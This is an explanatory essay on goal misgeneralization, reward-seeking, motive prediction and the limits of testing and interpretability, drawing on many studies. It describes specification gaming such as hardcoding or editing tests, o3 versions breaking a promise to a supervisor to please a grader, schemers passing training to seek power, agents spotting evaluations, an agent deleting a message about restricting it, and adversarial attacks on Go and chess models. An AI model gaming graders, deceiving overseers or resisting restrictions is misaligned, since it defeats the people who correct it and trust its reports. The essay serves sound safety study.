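Suppose the coin is away from the end in one CoinRun level in a thousand, so a = 0.001, and an agent that always runs to the end loses all 10 points in those levels. It averages 9.99 points per level, 0.01 less than a perfect agent. An agent that has learned the right goal but dies in one level in a hundred loses 0.1 on average, ten times as much, so it ranks lower on average reward than the agent that ignores the coin.

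Test scores from the same levels would hardly reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 levels has a 37 percent chance of containing no misplaced coin. If both kinds of agent also die in 5 percent of levels, each would have to play roughly 400,000 levels before the difference in their average scores was twice its standard error. A tester who suspected the problem could detect it within a few levels by moving the coin.

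### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If rare levels expose the wrong goal, one remedy is to train on them more often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a way to do this without knowing the wrong goal in advance.

They first prove that ordinary training can fail. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If the share a of levels that distinguish the two goals is at most ε, training can produce a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal. With a = 0.001, stopping within 0.001 of the best score does not rule this out. If 90 percent of levels distinguish the goals after deployment, and pursuing the wrong goal loses more than 0.8 in reward on each of them, the agent loses more than 0.72 per level on average.

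Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. Suppose one maze in a thousand has misplaced cheese, and an agent that ignores the cheese loses a full point on each of those mazes. Its average regret is 0.001, but if the adversary selects only those mazes, the agent's average regret rises to 1.

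If the agent can see the whole maze, a single policy can make the best moves in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen, including the mix it meets after deployment. Regret works better than raw reward because an adversary that only looked for low scores could fill the training with unsolvable mazes.

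This is a worst-case guarantee, like low exploitability in a game, and it also depends on finding the worst case. The adversary must be able to produce the levels that reveal which goal the agent learned, and the reward must be correct on those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The first usually had cheese in a corner, the second usually had it on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. One keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, while the other also makes small random edits to these levels. To measure regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. The researchers used the highest score the agent had reached on that level as a practical estimate, and also calculated the exact best score for comparison.

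| Task | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needed about 10% revealing levels | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Worked from about 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Needed about 10% | Editing levels worked at much lower shares with exact best scores, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated ones |

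With exact best scores, the method that edits levels was reliable in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. But nobody has exact best scores in a realistic task, so the method has to estimate them. The estimate failed in the task with keys and chests because the revealing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely reached a high score on them by chance. The method then underestimated how much better the agent could have done, and didn't select the levels the agent most needed to train on.

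When none of the training levels were revealing, the regret-based methods generally failed too. The exception was a version that could edit levels to make them revealing, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. These methods can make rare evidence about the agent's goal much more common, but someone still has to give them a way to produce that evidence.

No fixed share of training levels with misplaced goals is enough for every task. In CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2 percent of levels made a large difference, while ordinary training in the corner maze needed about 10 percent.

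### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Developers could choose better tests if they knew which wrong goals to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents again with a different object. They tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, in 276 combinations that included colors and shapes no agent had trained on.

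These agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects in their training mazes, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating. In about 90 percent of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents were still attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even if the second target didn't share them. If the two targets did share a feature, the agent became more attracted to it and learned less about the new feature.

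Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It uses the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the choices of those with two. So a record of all an agent's training objectives may help considerably in predicting what it will pursue, though the final objective alone is not enough.

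These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. Brown and Young's agents generally paid more attention to shape than to color, while Langosco's mouse favored color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. So even a simple rule such as "shape matters more" may not carry over to another maze task.

### Whether small agents are good evidence

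Much of this evidence comes from small networks in simple games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, five years after Langosco's team first posted it. A modern language model has been trained on a lot of text about coins and what people mean when they ask for one, so it might well generalize better than a network trained only on CoinRun. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so these examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

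Larger models can fail in a similar way, at least if researchers set them up to do so. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter language model to imitate two characters, "Alice", who answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. At first, the model acted as each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on identical questions marked B fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. A 27-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a capable model stop giving them elsewhere. But the researchers had built both characters into the model beforehand, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

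*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder effect in an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters that had not been trained to fail. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of these runs, compared with 76 percent without a key, a difference small enough to be chance. The model resembles the agent that collected too many keys, but it usually still reached the goal, so it is better described as distracted by keys than as pursuing them.

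### Whether "goal" is only a description

Another objection is that nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent has a goal at all, and that "it wants to go right" only summarizes its moves. Shah and colleagues largely accept this, and their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. For someone judging a promise, a summary is still useful if it correctly predicts new behavior. The agent walked through the wall, as "move right" predicted and "go to the wall" did not.

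*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use to tell goals from habits. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old place, and of a habit if it keeps going there. By this test, the mouse that still went to the empty corner had a habit. But it also found its way to the corner through mazes it had never seen, which it could not have done by repeating a fixed sequence of turns. Ordinary words like "goal" and "habit" don't fit this behavior very well, because the mouse adapted its route to each maze but kept going to the same place.

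Looking inside the network can show whether a goal is more than a summary of the agent's behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Langosco's mouse that had trained with cheese in a five-by-five area at the upper right of the maze. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, or grids of internal values, that tracked the cheese's position. They could often make the mouse go to a place they chose by raising just one of 32,768 values. This didn't work everywhere in the maze, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

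The mouse's destination varied with the layout of the maze, so it is also incomplete to say that the mouse had learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two places separated. The mouse reached the cheese in 71 percent of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the point where the paths split. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82 percent accuracy. Predicting the mouse's destination from a single goal, whether cheese or corner, would have been wrong in at least 28 percent of those mazes.

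## Predicting motives from the training process

Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that a full record of an agent's training might be enough to determine its motives, even if the objective alone is not. The record would cover the starting network, the tasks, the learning algorithm, the rewards the agent earned and the checks developers ran before releasing it.

The simplest prediction from such a record is that an agent trained with rewards will want reward.

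### Whether training with reward makes an agent want it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward usually won't make it a reward optimizer. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

The argument starts from what reward does during training. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the agent acts, and the algorithm then changes its weights by roughly

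learning rate × return × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with less weight on later ones. Training therefore reinforces an action with a return of 10 ten times as strongly as an action with a return of 1. But the reward need not be one of the network's inputs, and the update formula does not require the network to represent it.

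Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about trash, so the updates strengthen those computations. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could seize the button, but training has never strengthened a decision it made to get the button pressed. Seizing the button would also train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash, so a robot that cares about collecting trash has a reason not to.

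Turner argues that when training selects the agents that earn the most reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

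Some theorems seem to give a stronger guarantee, because they show that certain algorithms eventually reach the best possible policy for their reward function. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using the rewards and values of the states it can lead to. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, these estimates would eventually lead the agent to get it. But an agent that learns from experience would have to try everything to get such a guarantee, and Turner points out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The DQN agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge did not try everything even in the much smaller world of a video game.

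This is a strong argument against the view that agents trained with reward want reward by definition. It gives weaker support for the prediction that they won't want reward, because that prediction depends on a guess about which computations are active when the rewards arrive.

### Training that does produce reward-driven behavior

Some systems aim at reward because their developers designed them to. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves with a high predicted result. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model rates highest. Whatever the language model has learned, the whole system selects for reward each time it answers. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't give the agent an explicit model of its environment to plan with.

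Even this narrower claim has exceptions, because a model-free method can train a network that does its own learning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network with memory to choose between two slot machines. For each episode of 100 pulls, they drew a new fixed payout probability for each machine. At each pull, the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward.

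After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new machines, and it still learned which one gave more reward. The best five of 100 training runs lost less reward, on average, than two standard algorithms for such problems. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

Since the weights no longer changed, the learning must have happened in the network's internal activity. One learning algorithm had produced another, which learned from reward. This can make an agent much more flexible. A network without memory that has learned to pull the left machine will keep pulling it after someone swaps the two machines, while a network that remembers its rewards can switch after a few failures.

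I would not call this network a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, though, because earning reward was the whole task and the experiment never made the network choose between reward and the task. An agent that receives its rewards as input also won't necessarily respond to them. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received its past rewards too, yet it kept following the wrong guide.

Agents can also learn to make plans that aren't aimed at reward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a model-free agent had learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The plans they found inside the network were about where to move and where to push the boxes.

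We can therefore predict little about an agent's motives from the name of its training algorithm. It matters more whether the agent has access to its reward, or an estimate of it, when it acts. The variety of training tasks may matter too. Turner notes that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens skills specific to it, but both could strengthen a tendency to seek reward.

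### Wanting reward and gaming the task

When language models began to cheat on coding tasks, people asked Turner whether this had refuted the essay. Turner said no, because "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In reward optimization, an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as hardcoding a test's expected answers. Turner considers almost all cheating observed so far to be specification gaming.

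Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, toward editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong urge to tamper. But as Turner acknowledges, a test for tampering can't detect whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they earn reward. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean doing well, may be imitating text about AI systems, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

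Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training and so develops other goals first, much as people value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns from text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before it receives any. Training can therefore strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

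To disprove the prediction, a published result would have to show that, across varied tasks, a system given a clear choice between a higher reward signal and a completed task takes the higher signal more than 70 percent of the time. The behavior would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward, so even blatant hardcoding of test answers would not count.

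This standard is strict, and a model could fall far short of it and still be unsafe to rely on. For example, a model might never modify its reward function but still do what its grader rewards instead of what the user wants whenever the two differ.

### How much a model follows its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked for this weaker tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's older o3 model saved during a capabilities training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers didn't put these claims in the instructions because a capable model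 might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

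The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points within a single training run, so a reader could not tell from a description of the run alone how much a particular version's honesty depended on its grader. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew over training, while the way the models handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. These results come from one run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. They also don't meet Turner's test, because they show models changing their work to suit the grader, not trying to control the reward signal.

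The method also gave very different results for two models that had learned the same cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Part of the difference may come from the documents, which described an OpenAI grader. But Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster. Test editing is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model is motivated to satisfy its grader.

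### How training selects motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a more general way to reason from training to motives. They start from the principle that training strengthens the patterns of computation that lead to rewarded behavior. They define a motive as a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about some result. They use motives to summarize and predict an AI's choices, without claiming that the network contains a separate part for each motive.

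Their model is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good rating from another model, a simplified version looks like this:

actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

"Influence in deployment" means how much a motive shapes the agent's behavior once people are using the agent. We judge how well a motive does in training by finding its aim on the graph and asking whether pursuing that aim would increase the motive's influence. Wanting reward does very well. Wanting to pass only correct tests does less well, because an agent can get more reward by passing faulty tests too.

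Training strengthens some motives only if the agent lacks certain abilities. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass tests, so training strengthens the motive. An agent that can edit the file can raise the number without changing the reward that training uses, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that can fit the training process as well as possible:

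- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment itself, or something that directly leads to it. A reward-seeker is the standard example.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power, and they earn reward as a means to that end.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rating model, that together earn the highest reward in training.

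Ideal examples of all three would behave alike in training. They can behave very differently in deployment, where there may be no tests or rewards and the agent may have opportunities it never had before. A schemer that behaved well to get through training may then have more to gain by taking power.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between explanations only if some explanations predict it better than others. Suppose we initially think a kludge is 60 percent likely, a fitness-seeker 30 percent and a schemer 10 percent. If all three would behave the same way in training, the odds will still be 6 to 3 to 1 after a million episodes.

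Other considerations have to decide between them, and these conflict. A single aim that applies everywhere may take less of the network to represent than many local ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and training may favor agents that skip this step. On the other hand, the long-term goals that could lead to scheming far outnumber the goals that are close to reward. This last argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments for instrumental convergence, because its conclusion depends on how we count goals. Mallen and Shlegeris put no numbers on these considerations, so their model is more useful for listing candidates than for choosing one.

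Real agents also don't earn the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the shortcuts that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from text. The motive developers intended can survive for the same reason, even if a flawed reward slightly favors another.

### One habit with four explanations

Suppose a coding agent trains on tasks with automatic tests, and a few of the tests expect wrong answers. The agent learns to pass those tests by hardcoding the expected answers. A kludge might do this out of a habit of making visible tests pass. A reward-seeker does it because it earns reward, and a schemer does it to get through training with its own goal intact. Mallen and Shlegeris add in a footnote that the agent may have the intended motive but have learned the false belief that its developers want hardcoded answers.

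After release, a customer finds that one of their tests may be faulty. They tell the agent that neither they nor its developers want hardcoded answers, and ask it to report any faulty test. The table shows what we would expect from a clear case of each explanation.

| Explanation | It believes its grader only counts passed tests | It believes its grader rewards reporting faults | It finds a password that would turn off monitoring |
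|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge with a test-passing habit | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Ignores it, as no habit applies |
| Reward-seeker | Hardcodes | Reports the fault | Uses it if this would raise its reward |
| Schemer | Does whatever helps it stay in use | Reports the fault if this helps it stay in use | Uses it if this would bring lasting power at little risk |
| Intended motive, false belief corrected | Reports the fault | Reports the fault | Leaves it alone |

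The agent's training behavior was the same in every row. We have to test a case where satisfying the grader conflicts with satisfying the customer to tell a reward-seeker from an agent with the intended motive, as the o3 experiment did with the grader and OpenAI's leadership. Real cases would be messier. For example, a kludge might also include a habit of obeying explicit requests, and an agent with that habit could report the fault after all.

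A reward-seeker is harder to predict if it believes nobody will grade its work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls its behavior in this case ambiguous, but suggests that the agent may act as though it were still in training. Developers may also keep training the agent while people use it, so that it still has a reward to pursue.

Redwood Research also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an agent control over its own training in an isolated environment. A pure reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to cancel its release. An agent that mainly wants to be deployed should behave well. But the agent may not believe the offer, and if developers train it not to take the reward, it may learn only to distrust such offers.

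### What a training record narrows and leaves open

With a good record of training, developers can judge a motive unlikely if it would often have lost the agent a lot of reward. They can also see which motives remain plausible, so testers can look for situations in which those motives lead to different behavior. But the record has to include more than the rewards, because developers also select motives when they decide which models to release. Their checks may remove an agent that openly chases reward but leave a capable schemer, which has a strong incentive to pass them.

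The order of events can matter too. If an agent tries a shortcut early in training and gets caught a few times, it may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Two runs with the same objective and tasks could then produce agents with different motives. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't help much if training often works this way.

People can also agree on a detailed description of training and still disagree about what goals it would produce. *What goals will AIs have?* describes how developers might train an imaginary future AI, then lists the goals it could end up with. The AI might follow its written rules, its developers' intentions or a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward, something correlated with reward, or some other goal. It could also combine these, for example by following the rules in some situations and seeking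 reward in others.

The main argument that training will produce an agent that pursues reward is that any other goal will sometimes lead the agent to actions that earn less reward, and training will then correct that goal. The reply is that such conflicts may never come up in training, as in CoinRun, or may be too rare to change the goal in a finite number of training steps.

In May 2026, Mallen pointed out a larger gap in the behavioral selection model, which leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. Mallen thinks this reflection could be the main influence on its motives. Culture has greatly shaped human motives, alongside natural selection, and Mallen expects something similar once AI agents can work coherently for long enough and share what they learn. Their motives could then change after release, so even a correct prediction from the training record could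 become outdated.

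## Choosing between more tests and looking inside the network

Neither the objective nor a full training record determines what an agent will do, so anyone judging a promise about its behavior also needs evidence about the finished agent. They can test it by putting it in more situations and recording what it does. They can also inspect it by studying the numbers its network computes when making a decision.

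### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a Go program plays n games without a serious blunder. If it has the same chance p of blundering in every game, and the games are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

A large p makes a clean record very unlikely. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, we set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

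n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand games without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty testers who each ran a thousand games would see no failures.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Average failures in a million uses at that limit |
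|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The calculation for ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals was a little stricter than the 3/n rule. It allowed a 2.5 percent chance of overstating the minimum win rate instead of 5 percent, so showing a win rate of at least 99 percent would take about 370 games without a loss instead of 300.

If one of the thousand games does contain a blunder, the limit rises to about 0.47 percent. Developers who repair the flaw can't just drop that game from the record, because the repaired program is different and needs new tests. The games also have to be independent. A Go program that always plays the same move in the same position will repeat the same game against an equally predictable opponent, so a thousand of those games provide no more evidence than one.

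### When an opponent chooses the situations

The failure rate in a test is an average. If P(s) is how often situation s comes up and f(s) is the agent's chance of failing in it, the rate is

Σ P(s) × f(s)

and 3/n limits this sum only for the P that the testers used. Suppose that after release, no situation is more than K times as common as it was in the tests. Each term can then grow by a factor of at most K, so the failure rate is at most K × 3/n. After a thousand clean games, K = 10 gives a limit of 3 percent, which may still be useful. At K = 334, the limit passes 100 percent and says nothing.

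An opponent looking for a weakness can easily exceed the failure rate found in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of a ring. A tester who played a thousand ordinary games would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing such a loss, and would be right to report a failure rate below 0.3 percent. The ring-capturing adversary caused this loss in almost every game, nearly 10,000 times the supposed rate.

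KataGo's years of public play before the attack were a much larger test of the same kind, and apparently nobody exploited the flaw in that time. Wang and colleagues say they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary. They also list flaws that ordinary use did reveal. For example, networks often misjudge whether stones will escape a ladder, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. Wu therefore gave KataGo a separate hand-written module that works this out. As the paper points out, this kind of remedy is only available for known flaws.

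More years of public play would have lowered the upper bound on KataGo's failure rate in ordinary games, but would have given little evidence about its failure rate against an opponent who builds rings on purpose.

A language model can create the same mismatch without an opponent if it can tell tests from ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record puts an upper limit only on how often it fails when it suspects one.

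### Random tests and adversaries compared on one task

Chess allows a direct comparison between random tests and adversaries because a computer can immediately check whether a move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on chess games, giving them only the list of moves. Half of the models learned to predict the next move played, and the other half learned to predict all the legal moves. On new games of the same kind as their training games, models trained on the larger datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time.

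The researchers then had each model play Black in 1,000 games, each starting after ten moves taken from the model's training data. They varied how White chose its moves. In one setup, White was an adversary that looked one move ahead and picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The table shows how often two of the models eventually made an illegal move.

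| How White chose its moves | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own favorite legal move | 17% | 29% |
| A random legal move | 67% | 11% |
| The adversary's choice | 97% | About 39% |

Part of the difference from the 99.75 percent figure comes from counting games instead of moves. A model that makes a legal move 99.75 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of making at least one illegal move in a game where it moves 75 times. But every row of the table counts games, so this can't explain why the adversary found so many more errors than random play.

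The model trained on human games looks considerably safer, and a tester who tried only random moves would have found an illegal move in just 11 percent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was good at returning to familiar positions. When they started new games with 60 random moves, 30 per player, the adversary's success rate rose to 86 percent. Many of the models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length used in training.

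A single illegal move proves that a model hasn't fully learned the rules, but no number of legal moves can prove that it has. A random test puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, while an adversary puts a lower limit on the worst case. An adversary can fail because the attack was poor, as Tseng and colleagues found when they trained new adversaries that beat KataGo's repaired networks. Balogh and Jelasity tried an attack from earlier research that steers the game toward moves the model considers unlikely, and in most cases it did about as well as random moves. If they had used only that attack, they would have rated several models much too highly.

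The chess adversary also took very little compute. It needed no training, only the model's probabilities for its next move. The Go adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, so the compute needed for a worst-case search depends heavily on how quickly a tester can recognize a failure. An illegal chess move is obvious immediately, but the effect of a losing move in Go may not appear until many moves later.

### Consistency checks

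Testers often can't tell whether a superhuman agent's answer is right, but they can still check whether two of its answers are consistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for inconsistencies in three areas. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, then among the best language models, made forecasts in which a sports record got worse over time, which is impossible. A model they used as a judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a crime to the defendant's history.

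In each case at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and the testers don't need to know which. They need only two questions and a rule that connects them. But passing proves much less than failing, because an agent can be consistently wrong. KataGo could have passed many natural checks this way. If we turn a board with a dangerous ring upside down, the ring is still there, and the network may well misjudge it in the same way.

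A different check, for consistency, would have exposed the flaw. Changing one stone can break a ring while leaving the best move and the likely winner the same, so the program's estimate should hardly change, but it changes enormously. However, nobody had a reason to try this particular change until they suspected rings. If testers instead run consistency checks on randomly chosen positions, the 3/n rule applies again, and it puts an upper limit on how often the agent contradicts itself, not on how often it is wrong.

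In some games against the adversary, KataGo's estimated chance of winning swung wildly within a few moves. A tester could spot this inconsistency without knowing about rings, and searching public games for such swings might have revealed the flaw earlier. However, strong programs' estimates also shift for good reasons in complicated fights.

### Changing one condition at a time

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that a deliberate search for bad behavior can prove that the behavior is possible but leaves unclear how common it is. The reason for the behavior is often unclear too. For example, an agent that deletes a message recommending restrictions on it may be protecting itself or may have misunderstood its instructions.

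To separate such explanations, the institute built 11 test environments with 12 factors that it could switch on and off, such as whether humans were monitoring the agent or whether their aims conflicted with its own. It ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models, setting the factors at random. Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they would matter to an agent protecting its goals. The others included clearer instructions and the date of the scenario.

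Strategic factors explained roughly half of the changes in behavior overall, and about 30 to 70 percent for most individual models. Giving an agent a goal that conflicted with its operators' aims multiplied the odds of forbidden actions by roughly 1.5. Telling it not to do things that people would disapprove of also had a large effect. The researchers acknowledge that the split between strategic and other factors depends on which factors they chose, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of how strategic these models are.

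This type of test can support a conditional guarantee, for example that an agent breaks rules less often when its instructions forbid the behavior. It does not show why a conflict of goals affects the agent's behavior. The agent might be pursuing its own goal against its operators, or the conflict might draw its attention to an action it would otherwise have overlooked. These explanations predict different behavior in untested situations, which is the main reason to look inside the network.

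### What researchers saw inside KataGo

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs) could greatly help us limit the range of errors a system might make. Testing can't do this for situations nobody has tried. KataGo's moves all come from its weights and its search, so a person who fully understood both could in principle have found the ring flaw without playing a game.

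Wang's team looked inside KataGo only after the attack had worked. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring of stones was complete in one position and broken in the other. The state of the game was otherwise almost the same. They then ran both positions through the network, without search, and compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes.

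The clearest difference was in layer 26. This layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. When the researchers broke the ring by changing only a stone or two, the numbers in two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. They then compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions, and the same channels stood out.

Two further comparisons suggest that these channels respond to rings. When the ring was complete but in no danger, the difference was still visible but fainter. When both positions had a broken ring and differed only in where one stone stood, the channels showed nothing unusual.

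The channels in layer 26 may still be receiving a wrong result from an earlier layer, since the retrained network starts to differ clearly from the old one at around layer 16, and more sharply from layer 21. The researchers describe the channels as a possible target for later interventions. In the maze-solving mouse, by contrast, researchers changed the channels that tracked the cheese and could often redirect the mouse, which is much stronger evidence of what a channel does.

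Knowing about rings made this study possible. The network has about 40 layers of this kind, with roughly 10,000 channels in total, and almost any two positions will produce differences in many of those channels. The researchers knew which two positions to compare because the adversary had already shown them what KataGo misjudges. Inspecting the network then narrowed down where the misjudgment occurs, which might help someone repair it, but did not help discover it.

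### Knowing everything the program knows

A much more ambitious goal is to understand everything that the best current Go program has learned about Go. Someone who achieved this could predict, without running a test, how the program would respond to a new strategy, such as an opponent copying all its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights. They would have to keep updating their understanding, because the best program changes every year or so.

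Critics doubt that the goal is achievable, or even well defined. Part of a program's skill may consist of adding up 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by its own number. The only short explanation of those numbers may be that they predict the winner well. Chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, are an extreme case. People fully understand how a computer builds these tables, but they can't learn the contents the way they learn a principle.

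Other critics object to saying that the network "knows" things. A person who knows something about Go can usually state it, while a game that KataGo learned from may have left only tiny changes in many weights. On this view, a full description of how the network works would be knowledge that we have and the network never had.

Defenders of the goal can reply with a weaker version, in which a person has a system that correctly answers any question about what the program has learned, without having to hold all that knowledge at once. An endgame table already meets this standard, since we can look up whether a certain position is a win for White. This seems a more sensible aim, and such a system would be very valuable for explaining a failure. But it has the same gap as the study of layer 26 when it comes to judging a promise. We would learn that KataGo evaluates a certain ring as safe only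 if we asked about that ring, and we would still need an independent reason to think the evaluation was wrong.

### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give whatever answers it believed reward models wrongly favor, even when these were worse for the user. They then gave the model to four teams without telling them its objective. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to discover it.

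This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped on its own, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. A customer deciding whether to trust someone else's model will often have access to neither the network's internals nor the training data.

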